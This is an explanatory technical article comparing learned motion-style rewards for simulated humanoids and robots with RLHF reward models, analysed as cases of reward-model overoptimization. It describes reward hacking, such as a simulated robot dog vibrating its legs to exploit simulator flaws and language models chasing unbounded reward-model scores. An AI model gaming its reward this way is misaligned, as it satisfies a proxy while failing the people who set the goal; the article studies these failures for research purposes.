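# Learned motion-style rewards as a case of reward-model overoptimization

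## What style rewards, reward models and overoptimization are

A style reward is a score for how closely the movement of a simulated character or a legged robot resembles recorded motion. A neural network computes the score, and a training program adjusts the controller to raise it. Developers of language models do something similar with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. In both cases, a trained network stands in for a human judgment that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. Training can raise either score without improving what the designers cared about, which researchers call overoptimization.

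### A humanoid told to move at a set speed

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the program that selects actions, by trial and error, using a score for each result. In *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind many of today's style rewards, the policy is a neural network that controls a simulated humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom, meaning 34 independent ways its body can move. Thirty times a second, the policy receives the state of the body and the current command and outputs an action, which is a target position for each joint. A simple controller turns these targets into force. The physics simulator computes what happens next, and the training program returns a number, the reward. Over 100 to 300 million such steps, the training algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that bring a larger total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

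In one of the tasks the humanoid must travel in a given direction at a target speed v*, which the program picks at random between 1 and 5 metres per second. The task reward, which measures success at the command and nothing more, is

r = exp(−0.25 (v* − v)²)

where v is the speed of the body's centre of mass in the commanded direction. A perfect match earns 1. An error of one metre per second earns about 0.78, and an error of two about 0.37.

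The formula includes nothing else about the body. A humanoid that strides, hops on one leg or throws itself forward with its arms gets the same reward, as long as its centre of mass travels at the right speed. Peng and colleagues end an attempt early if anything but the feet touches the ground, which prevents crawling but still allows most other odd movements.

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, rewarded a simulated humanoid mainly for forward speed, with small extra terms for using little torque, keeping to the middle of the track and not falling. They got what they called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". The gaits varied a good deal between runs with identical settings, sometimes with no difference in performance, and some runs produced gaits that were pleasant to look at. A simple reward therefore allows natural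 movement but does not favour it.

*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compares three kinds of reward on a simulated robot dog at four speeds. With a task reward alone, the policy learned to move by vibrating its legs violently against the ground, exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator. It came closest to the commanded speed at three of the four speeds, so it was arguably the best policy on the task alone, but its motion was too violent to run on the real robot. At a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second, it averaged 0.82 and had a cost of transport (mechanical power divided by weight times speed) of 8.00. A policy with a learned style reward averaged 0.77, with a cost of transport of 0.93.

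The obvious remedy is to write more terms into the reward. The hand-written version in that comparison has 13 separately weighted style terms, including penalties for torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action, collisions and hard footfalls. It works tolerably well, with a cost of transport of 1.37 at the same command. But most of the terms exist to suppress a particular bad behaviour that someone observed, and the weights need tuning. Humanoid rewards have traditionally often had 20 or more terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), which also shows that a compact set is enough for robust walking when no particular style is required. When style does matter, *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) points out that even a carefully tuned reward may leave unnatural quirks, because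 it contains no template of human movement.

Natural movement is much easier to find examples of than to define. Animators have tried general principles such as symmetry, stability and least effort. Peng and colleagues grant that these help, but not for every behaviour, and the balance between them may need adjusting for each new task. Least effort is a poor guide to a cartwheel, and stability to a back-flip, and both are among the motions they trained.

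### Two learned substitutes

The first substitute is a motion discriminator, a network trained to distinguish recorded motion from the policy's own. In AMP, its input is two successive moments of movement, described by the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. It gives a high score to movement that resembles the recordings, without comparing it to any one clip. The program converts this score into the style reward and adds it to the task reward; Peng and colleagues gave the two equal weight. The policy now earns reward for going at the right speed and for moving in a way that is hard to distinguish from the recordings. This method is called adversarial imitation learning because the policy and the discriminator train against each other.

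The recordings were 434 seconds of eight people walking, jogging and running. The humanoid trained on them walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and began to run near 4.5, although the task reward contains nothing about gaits. Policies trained only on walking clips never ran and failed to reach the higher speeds.

The idea was a few years old by then. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017) had applied it to a humanoid, though with more difficulty. It is now common practice. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes motion priors, the field's usual name for such learned measures of style, as a central component of humanoid control by reinforcement learning. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026), a project on robots that evade fast-moving obstacles, used 90 clips of people dodging and trained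 a separate discriminator for each of four directions.

The second substitute, the reward model, is a network fitted to people's comparisons. Here the policy is a language model, its actions are words, and the quality that is hard to write as a formula is how good a reply is. People read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns from these choices to score any single reply, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to raise that score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, list summarization, question answering and general assistance among the uses of this method.

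Both scores are learned rewards, and some authors do not distinguish between them. For example, the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats adversarial training as one more way to obtain a reward model. The narrower usage, in which a reward model is a network fitted to preferences, is still useful because the two rewards are learned from different kinds of data. A preference comparison records a person's judgment and can cover bad replies as well as good ones. Motion recordings contain only examples to copy, and nobody labels what is wrong with a bad walk. Training instead uses the policy's own movement as the negative example, whether or not it is bad.

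A discriminator therefore measures how closely motion resembles a dataset. Whether that resemblance makes the motion natural depends on the clips people chose. The robot dog's dataset was 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd moving, which surely leaves out many good ways for a dog to move.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

A learned reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something else. The gold reward is whatever experimenters treat as the truth that the proxy approximates. For a chatbot, the natural candidate is its users' judgment, and for the humanoid it is perhaps viewers' judgment. Both are expensive to collect in quantity, so experimenters often choose a gold reward that a computer can calculate. Gao and colleagues, for instance, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it.

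The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is an adage and does not specify when the collapse comes or how bad it is.

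The robot dog shows how overoptimization works even when the reward is not learned. In real dogs, moving forward at a steady 0.8 metres per second goes together with walking, because real dogs do not move by vibrating. But training searches every behaviour the simulator allows, so it reaches some that achieve this speed without walking, and nothing in the reward steers it back. A learned reward adds another source of error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that reward models can overfit like any other fitted model. Their scores may then be badly wrong on outputs unlike their training data, and heavy optimization tends to produce such outputs.

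Overoptimization, in the strict sense, occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. It is a property of a whole training run, and detecting it requires measuring both rewards. Exploitation is a behaviour in which the policy earns a high learned reward by doing something the reward was meant to exclude. The two often occur together, but a policy can exploit one flaw in its reward and still get better overall.

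Some failures are neither of these. When Peng and colleagues trained a character to do a front-flip, it often learned to shuffle forwards to avoid falling. They attributed this to a local optimum, meaning that training settled on a behaviour that small changes could not improve, although a better one existed. If so, the search failed and the reward may not have been at fault. Mode collapse is a separate problem in which the policy reproduces only a few of the behaviours in the data, though each may look natural. Peng and colleagues list it among the weaknesses of their method.

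To discuss how far is too far, researchers need a measure of distance. For language models they generally use the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the trained policy π from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

KL = average, over outputs y that π produces, of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies give every output the same probability. If the trained policy always gives one particular reply, and the reference policy gives that reply one time in a hundred, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased.

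KL divergence from the starting policy is an awkward measure for motion. A language model can already write when reinforcement learning begins, so it makes sense to keep it near its starting point. A humanoid's policy cannot walk at first, and training is meant to move it far from that start. KL divergence is also used in training legged robots, but for a different purpose. Escontrela and colleagues tuned the learning rate to hold it at about 0.01, which controls how fast the policy changes but does not limit how far it ends up from where it started.

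### Why the comparison is natural, and where it is difficult

Gao and colleagues write that Goodhart's law applies in machine learning wherever the proxy comes from "static learned models, such as discriminators and reward models", and that too much optimization against such a model eventually harms the true objective. Their experiments are all on language models, but with motion-style rewards too, a network fitted to a limited set of examples scores behaviour, and a policy trains to raise the score.

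The reward model in Gao and colleagues' set-up is static. It is a frozen reward, one that does not change while the policy trains on it, whereas a motion discriminator is normally a co-trained reward. In each round of the AMP algorithm, the policy moves the character and the current discriminator scores the movement. The program then updates the discriminator on a batch of recorded motion and a batch of the policy's own recent and older motion, before updating the policy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) still train policy and discriminator jointly in this way in *ADP*, for humanoids that must recover from a shove.

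Suppose the policy finds a twitch that a co-trained discriminator mistakenly scores highly. Within a few rounds, the discriminator trains on the twitch as an example of the policy's movement, and the twitch's score should drop if it is absent from the recordings. With a frozen reward, the mistake would remain for the whole run. In the ideal case, a co-trained discriminator's score depends only on the density ratio, which is how likely a movement is in the recordings divided by how likely it is under the policy. An ordinary step can therefore score well while the policy rarely takes it, then score poorly once the policy takes it all the time.

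The changing discriminator complicates both the definition of overoptimization and the remedy for it. "The learned reward keeps rising" has a clear meaning if the reward is a fixed function. But the style rewards from the first and thousandth rounds come from different versions of the discriminator, so a flat curve may mean only that the policy and the discriminator both improved.

Co-training does not necessarily make a style reward safe. The updates use the same recordings and the policy's own motion, and no person reviews the result. If the recordings or the discriminator's input features omit something viewers care about, further training will not add it.

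Some style rewards are frozen. In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model (a network that learns to remove noise from data) on recorded motion, froze it, and used it as a reward for many different policies. They did this mostly for practical reasons, since an adversarial discriminator usually has to be retrained for each new policy, which requires keeping the original recordings indefinitely. Mo and colleagues have since built on both a discriminator that keeps learning and a diffusion model that stays fixed. Motion researchers can therefore choose whether to freeze the reward, and can study the effects of freezing without turning to work on language.

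To what extent do style rewards and reward models fail in the same ways, and how much of any difference comes from updating the reward as the policy learns? The evidence is best considered by kind, because a theorem about an ideal discriminator and a viewer's opinion of a walking robot bear on different parts of the question. The kinds are theory, measured curves of learned reward against gold reward, ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see its effect), comparisons of frozen with co-trained rewards, human ratings, and systems in use.

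## How a motion discriminator and a preference model are trained and turned into rewards

Adversarial style rewards come from a method for imitating an expert. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) set out to train a policy from recorded expert behaviour, without a reward or further examples from the expert. The usual approach was to search for a cost function under which the expert's behaviour came out best, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and then train a policy on that cost function. Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms had to run reinforcement learning repeatedly to find the cost function, which took an extremely large amount of computation.

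Ho and Ermon trained the cost and the policy together instead. They took the idea from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their discriminator D takes a state s and an action a, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, high for the policy's behaviour and low for the expert's. Apart from an optional term that encourages varied actions, both networks train on the same quantity:

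average over the policy's behaviour of log D(s, a) + average over the expert's behaviour of log(1 − D(s, a))

The discriminator's updates raise this quantity and the policy's updates lower it. With the best possible discriminator, it measures how far the policy's distribution of states and actions is from the expert's. It reaches its minimum only when the two are identical, so the ideal policy copies the expert exactly. Ho and Ermon tested the method on simulated walking and running bodies, using other trained policies as the experts. The method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on the humanoid it matched the expert at every dataset size.

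### What the motion discriminator takes as input

Motion capture records the positions of an actor's limbs but not the commands that moved them. In adversarial motion priors (AMP), Peng and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator a state transition instead of a state and action. A state transition is a state s and the state s′ a thirtieth of a second later. The simulated character may be physically unable to reproduce some recorded transitions exactly because its body differs from the actor's, but the discriminator was still useful for guiding a wide range of movements.

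The discriminator receives only a short list of state features, covering the pelvis, joints, hands and feet. A fixed function computes them relative to the character's pelvis and facing direction, so the same walk gives the same features whether it heads north or east. The list leaves out the commanded speed, the target and any ball or obstacle, so developers can use the same clips for different tasks without labelling them. It also leaves out joint torques, so wasted effort can lower the score only if it changes the visible motion.

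If a character switched between walking and jogging every few seconds for no reason, each pair of moments a thirtieth of a second apart might still resemble something in the recordings. Several later systems use longer inputs. Lee and colleagues give their discriminator a window of motion, and *SkillX* (2026), a humanoid soccer project, scores whole motion segments. *Synthesizing Physical Character-Scene Interactions* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds the position and orientation of nearby objects to the input, because a sitting movement is realistic only if there is something to sit on.

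### The least-squares loss and the gradient penalty

The discriminator is trained to predict whether a transition came from the recordings or from the policy. Nobody has to label the training examples, because the source of each transition is already known.

Ho and Ermon's logarithmic loss passes the discriminator's raw score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. Once the discriminator can separate the two kinds of motion easily, even a real improvement in a bad movement may hardly change its output, and the policy has little to learn from. Peng and colleagues avoided this with a least-squares loss, which leaves the score unsquashed and pulls it towards 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the policy's:

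average over recordings of (D − 1)² + average over the policy's motion of (D + 1)²

A recorded transition with a score of 0.6 adds 0.16 to this loss. A policy transition with the same score adds 2.56, and the next update will lower the score of such transitions. A transition that is equally common in the recorded and policy data ends up with a score near 0, because the two loss terms push the score equally in opposite directions.

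The full loss has a third term, the gradient penalty:

(w / 2) × average over recordings of ‖∇D‖²

Here ∇D is the slope of the score, or how much it changes when the features change slightly, and w is a weight that Peng and colleagues set to 10. If a stride slightly longer than the recorded one scores higher, the policy gets more reward by overshooting the recording. Later updates to the discriminator push the policy back, and the two networks may oscillate instead of settling. The penalty flattens the score around recorded motion, which removes the incentive to overshoot. Peng and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the penalty was the most important component.

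In an image generator, training can pass the discriminator's slope straight back into the network that drew the picture. Here the physics simulator sits between the policy and the discriminator, and, as Lee and colleagues point out about their own version, the discriminator affects the policy only through the reward. A reward model likewise affects a language model only through the reward. In both cases, the policy's output is scored with a number, and training has to find by trial which changes to the policy raise it.

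### From the discriminator's score to a style reward

AMP converts the score into a reward with the formula

r = max(0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²)

When the discriminator firmly classifies a transition as the policy's own motion, with D = −1, the reward is 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0. At D = 0, where the score favours neither source, the reward is already 0.75. It peaks at 1 when D = 1, the target for recorded motion, then falls to 0.75 at D = 2 and 0 at D = 3. The reward is also 0 for any score below −1 or above 3.

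The style reward is therefore highest when the discriminator's score, D, is 1. Moving from −1 to 0 gains three times as much as moving from 0 to 1, so most of the benefit comes from getting rid of obviously unnatural motion. The reward falls again above 1, which matters because nothing in the network limits D. If the discriminator mistakenly gave an odd posture a score of 3, the policy would earn no style reward for it. An odd posture with a mistaken score of 1 would still earn the full reward, so the formula protects only against extreme errors. Peng and colleagues describe the scaling and clipping as common practice for keeping rewards between 0 and 1, not as a safeguard.

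*Humanoid Dodgeball* and *SkillX* still use this formula unchanged, but much of the work called AMP uses a different one. Mo and colleagues, for example, restate the original method with labels of 1 and 0 and a logarithmic loss. Hassan and colleagues, including Peng, use the reward −log(1 − D), where D is now the estimated probability that a transition is recorded. This reward grows without limit as D approaches 1.

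skrl's *Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP)*, the documentation of a reinforcement learning software library, gives a version with a cap:

r = −2 log(max(1 − sigmoid(D), 0.0001))

With this formula, a raw score of 0 gives a reward of about 1.4, a score of 3 gives about 6.1, and the reward rises to a ceiling of about 18.4. These raw scores are on a different scale from those of the least-squares version. The reward never falls as the score rises, and no score marks a movement as realistic enough. skrl has other restraints, including a gradient penalty and a penalty on large weights in the discriminator's last layer, which discourages extreme scores. Any claim that style rewards are bounded, or that they stop increasing as scores keep rising, must be about a specific version.

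### One round of AMP training

AMP starts with an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, and repeats the following steps:

1. The policy controls the character until the program has collected 4,096 transitions. Each attempt starts from a random moment in one of the recordings, so the character begins in a realistic pose even when the policy cannot yet walk.
2. The current discriminator scores every transition. The program converts the score into a style reward, adds the task reward, and stores the motion in a replay buffer, a memory of the policy's recent and older behaviour.
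3. The program updates the discriminator several times, each time on 256 transitions from the recordings and 256 from the replay buffer.
4. It then updates the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely, using the rewards from step 2.

The replay buffer holds 100,000 entries, or roughly the last 24 rounds if each entry is one transition. It keeps the discriminator from fitting only the latest batch. Bad motions the policy has just stopped producing also stay among the negative examples for a while, which should make it harder for the policy to return to them immediately.

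The policy update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one step. Peng and colleagues set the clipping threshold to 0.02, a tighter limit than skrl's default of 0.2. Each policy trains on 100 to 300 million transitions, which takes about 24,000 to 73,000 rounds, and the discriminator changes in every round.

The reward in step 2 is a plain weighted sum:

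r = 0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

In the speed-matching task, a humanoid that moves at exactly the right speed with a discriminator score of −1 receives a reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. One that moves just like the recordings, with a score of 1, but is 2 metres per second off receives 0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.68. Being 1 metre per second off with a score of 0 gives about 0.76. A high value for one reward can make up for a low value for the other. A policy may therefore learn a somewhat unnatural gait if the commanded speed requires it, and how unnatural the gait becomes depends on the weights that people chose.

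### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The preference method also began with moving bodies, so the two kinds of learned reward differ in more than whether they are applied to motion or text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips, mostly of simulated robots or Atari games. The person picked the better clip, called it a tie, or declined to compare them, usually within three to five seconds. A network learned a reward from these answers while the policy trained on that reward. With about an hour of a person's time, the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without anyone supplying a recording of one or a formula for the reward.

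Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. For two items A and B with scores r_A and r_B, it gives

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and with a 3-point lead, 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

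Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this to the language models that OpenAI called InstructGPT. They first trained a model on replies written by hired labellers. Then they had the labellers rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The reward model was itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs one number for a prompt and reply. For each pair, the loss is

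loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the two replies have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 when the preferred reply leads by 3 points and rises to 3.05 when it trails by 3. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. The comparisons indicate which reply is better, but not whether either is good enough. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own replies averaged 0, while Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average score to 0. The least-squares discriminator instead has a fixed target of 1 or −1 for every training example.

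Preference labels are also noisier than a discriminator's labels, which are correct by construction. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 70% of those made by the group left out. The small difference suggests that the models had learned preferences the labellers shared, at least among people whom one company had recruited and instructed. The result gives little indication of how the scores behave once a policy starts to optimize them.

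### Training a language model on the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for the whole procedure, then trains the language model to raise the score. Most versions subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference model give to that reply. The logarithm's average over the policy's replies is the KL divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reference can be an earlier checkpoint from the same training instead of the starting model.

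β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the policy makes each of them twice as probable as the reference model does. The logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole reply is then 100 × log 2, or about 69. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 6.9 points, which would cancel a large gain in score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses β = 0.0001 in its experiments, which would make the penalty 0.007 points. Two studies that both use a KL penalty may therefore restrain their policies to very different degrees.

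The penalty preserves the starting model's abilities and style. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that it also keeps the policy's replies close to those in the reward model's training data, where the model's scores are more trustworthy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program usually applies the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score once, at the end of the reply. That score has to cover the whole reply, whereas a character trained with AMP receives 600 style rewards in 20 seconds of movement, none of which is based on the whole performance.

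The score r usually has no upper limit. If the policy finds a reply that scores 10, it receives a reward of 10, even if nothing in the training data scored close to that. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue against this and recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. They apply a sigmoid to the difference between the reply's score and that of a reference reply. A lead of 2 points earns 0.88 and a lead of 10 earns almost exactly 1, so the policy has little reason to pursue extreme scores. The 2021 AMP formula meets both of their conditions up to its peak, although Peng and colleagues arrived at it for more ordinary reasons. Whether the reward is bounded therefore depends on how developers convert the score, not on whether the score came from recordings or comparisons.

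### The two methods side by side

The table compares AMP in its original form with the most common form of RLHF.

| | Motion discriminator (AMP) | Reward model (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | Recorded motion or the policy's own motion, labelled automatically | Which of two replies a person preferred |
| **How human judgment enters** | People choose the recordings, the input features and the reward weights | People compare replies, following the developer's instructions |
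| **What one score covers** | Two successive moments of movement | A whole reply |
| **Range of the reward** | 0 to 1, with its peak at D = 1 | No fixed limits |
| **What anchors the policy** | The recordings, by way of the discriminator | A KL penalty for leaving the reference model |
| **Is the reward updated?** | Yes, in every round, with no new human input | Not while the policy trains; a better version needs new comparisons |
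| **Best possible policy under the learned reward** | One that imitates the recordings | One whose replies score higher than any example, if it can find them |

Human judgment enters AMP indirectly, when people choose the discriminator's motion clips before training. One of Peng and colleagues' datasets was a single 18-second clip of an actor walking like a zombie, and the resulting policy shambled towards its target as intended. The discriminator had no information that this is a poor way to walk, and it would have given a healthy stride a low score. People can also add judgment by sorting the clips. *SkillX* trains a separate discriminator for each soccer skill, because a shared one can give ambiguous guidance about which style belongs to which skill.

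Updating AMP's discriminator adds no new human judgments, whereas updating a preference model usually requires them. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training a policy, though most of their own comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Wolf and colleagues ran four such cycles, with a larger reward model in place of the labellers, and held the reward fixed within each cycle. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training and found that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Their reward was co-trained, like AMP's, but each update used new human judgments of the policy's latest behaviour. When a co-trained reward holds up better than a frozen one, it therefore matters whether its updates included new human judgments.

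The last row of the table shows perhaps the deepest difference. Peng (2025) describes AMP in *MimicKit*, a software framework for motion imitation, as matching the overall distribution of behaviour in a dataset. Once the match is perfect, the style reward no longer pushes the policy to change. That can be a drawback when the recorded motions are not good enough for the task. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies AMP to only some gaits, because the discriminator would penalize the more extreme movements a robot needs to run fast or jump high.

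A reward model gives the policy no such point at which to stop. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for behaviour that people can recognize but not demonstrate, and comparisons can in principle lead a policy beyond anything in the data. There is some evidence that they do, since Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the models trained on the reward model's score to those trained only on written demonstrations. But this also carries a risk, because the highest-scoring replies may be ones that no labeller has seen.

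The task reward in AMP can also pull a policy away from the recordings. When Peng and colleagues added clips of people getting up from the ground, their humanoid learned to tuck into a roll as it fell forwards, which got it back on its feet sooner. None of the clips showed this roll. The style reward kept it close to human motion, but the incentive to learn it probably came from the task reward.

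## What theory predicts when a policy optimizes a learned reward

Peng and colleagues' humanoid presumably lost some style reward when it learned to roll as it fell. Whether such a trade raises the total reward depends on how much the discriminator lowers the style reward for motions that are not in the recordings. A short calculation gives the size of this reduction for an ideal discriminator, one with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function.

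### The ideal score is a density ratio

The general result is easiest to follow in a language experiment. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) train a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, using only the teacher's written replies. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's reply to a prompt higher than the student's, and the score it gives the student's reply is the student's reward. AMP uses the same setup with recorded motion in place of the teacher's replies, but here the discriminator is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the one used for reward models.

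Let τ(y) be the probability that the teacher gives reply y, and q(y) the probability of y among the student replies that serve as negative examples. Ma and colleagues prove that the score with the lowest possible loss is

score(y) = log( τ(y) / q(y) ) + c

where c is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it does not affect comparisons.

For any two replies i and j, a comparison has i from the teacher and j from the student with probability τ(i) q(j), and the reverse with probability τ(j) q(i). The loss is lowest when the difference between their scores equals the log odds that i is the teacher's reply, which is log( τ(i) q(j) / (τ(j) q(i)) ). This equals log( τ(i)/q(i) ) minus log( τ(j)/q(j) ), so the formula above gives the right difference for every pair.

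In Ma and colleagues' example, there are two types of reply, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student only 20%, so the ideal score of A exceeds that of B by log 4 − log 0.25, or about 2.77. If the student learns to give A 80% of the time as well, the gap falls to 0. If the student overshoots to 90%, the gap is about −0.8, and B scores higher even though the replies themselves have not changed. A reply scores well when the student gives it too rarely compared with the teacher, and the score reflects quality only to the extent that the teacher's habits are good.

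A reward model trained on the same loss does not depend on the policy in this way, because its labels come from people. Someone who prefers A to B will usually still prefer A when the policy always produces it. The dependence on the policy comes from labelling examples by their source and then refreshing them, not from the loss formula.

Since q changes whenever the student does, Ma and colleagues kept some of the student's older replies among the negative examples, which modestly improved their students. If half the negatives come from a period when the student gave A and B equally often, the gap in the example shrinks from 2.77 to 2.01. AMP's replay buffer has the same effect.

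The theorem holds only if every reply has nonzero probability under both the teacher and the student. For a motion that appears neither in the recordings nor in the policy's behaviour, the ratio is 0/0 and the ideal score is undefined. A real network still outputs a score for that motion, which may be high. Co-training may correct such an error only slowly. If a new twitch makes up 10% of the latest round of AMP training, and the replay buffer covers about 24 rounds, only about one of the 256 negative transitions in each batch contains the twitch.

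### What the ideal AMP reward pays

The same reasoning works for AMP's least-squares loss. Consider one transition, with probability p_data in the recordings and p_policy in the policy's motion. Its contribution to the loss is

p_data (D − 1)² + p_policy (D + 1)²

This is lowest at

D* = (p_data − p_policy) / (p_data + p_policy)

Putting D* into AMP's reward formula gives

r = 1 − ( p_policy / (p_data + p_policy) )²

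| How common the motion is | Ideal score D* | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the recordings | −1 | 0 |
| Four times as common in the policy as in the recordings | −0.60 | 0.36 |
| Twice as common in the policy | −0.33 | 0.56 |
| Equally common in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Twice as common in the recordings | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Recorded, but never produced by the policy | 1 | 1 |

A policy that copies the recordings perfectly therefore earns 0.75 per step, not 1. Only recorded motion that the policy never produces would earn 1, and its reward drops once the policy begins to use it. If the discriminator is ideal for the current policy, the average style reward cannot exceed 0.75, because the reward rises ever more slowly as the ratio p_data/p_policy increases, and this ratio averages at most 1 over the policy's own motion. An average that stays well above 0.75 is thus a sign that the discriminator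 has fallen behind, not that the motion is superb. An average of 0.75 does not prove that the motion is good, because a discriminator that cannot distinguish recorded motion from the policy's gives 0.75 to everything.

Peng and colleagues write that the least-squares objective minimizes the Pearson χ² divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, between the recordings and the policy's motion, but the theorem they rely on does not cover AMP. *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) proves it for a different pair of distributions (the sum of data and generated samples against twice the generated samples), and only if the generator's target score is halfway between the two labels. With labels of 1 and −1, that target would be 0, whereas AMP's reward peaks at a score of 1. Without a task reward, ideal training would still settle at a perfect match between the policy's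 motion and the recordings. At any other point, some recorded motion is rarer in the policy than in the recordings, so it receives a higher reward than the policy's other motion.

### When the task reward outweighs the style reward

Suppose the recordings contain two equally common gaits, A and B, and the task reward is t higher per step for A. The task and style rewards have equal weights, and the effects of one step on later ones can be ignored.

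If A has no task advantage over B (t = 0), the policy settles at half A and half B. If t is positive, the policy shifts towards A, which lowers A's style reward and raises B's, until B's style advantage equals t. At 80% A, the style reward is 0.62 for A and 0.92 for B, a gap of about 0.30, so t = 0.3 leads to roughly 80% A. With t = 0.1, the policy settles at 60% A. The gap reaches its maximum of 0.444 when the policy uses only A, where A's style reward is 0.556 and B's would be 1. If t is larger than this maximum, gait B disappears. This is mode collapse, even though the discriminator has made no mistake and both gaits are natural.

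A motion that the recordings do not contain earns a style reward of 0, while recorded motion earns 0.75 when the policy matches the recordings perfectly. With equal task and style weights, switching from that match to the new motion increases total reward if the new motion's task reward is more than 0.75 higher. In AMP's speed task, that happens when recorded motion would miss the commanded speed by more than about 2.35 metres per second and the new motion would hit it exactly. Doubling the task weight relative to the style weight lowers the threshold to 0.375.

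Trained policies do not always match this calculation. A character that can walk no faster than 2 metres per second but is commanded to move at 5 gets a task reward of about 0.11. Running at the commanded speed would add 0.89, which is above the threshold, so the calculation predicts running even if the recordings show only walking. But Peng and colleagues' policies trained only on walking clips never ran. The calculation assumes that training can reach any policy, and the route from walking to running may pass through clumsy movements that earn little of either reward.

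A policy can therefore move badly for two reasons. The discriminator may give bad motion a high score, which is an error in the learned reward and the only one of the two cases that corresponds to reward-model overoptimization. Or the discriminator may correctly give the motion a low score, but the weights are badly chosen and the task reward more than makes up for it. Developers can tell the two apart by checking the style reward alone during the bad motion. If it is near 0, a larger style weight may solve the problem. If it is 0.75 or more, a larger weight will make things worse, and the developers need better recordings, different input features or a better-trained discriminator.

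### Where the ideal discriminator misleads

The discriminator receives only selected features, so its ideal score depends only on how common those features are in the recorded motion relative to the policy's motion. Two motions with identical features earn the same style reward, even if one wastes far more torque or ignores the command. If one recorded step in ten is a stumble, and one command in ten is to turn left, a policy could stumble at every left turn and nowhere else without losing any style reward.

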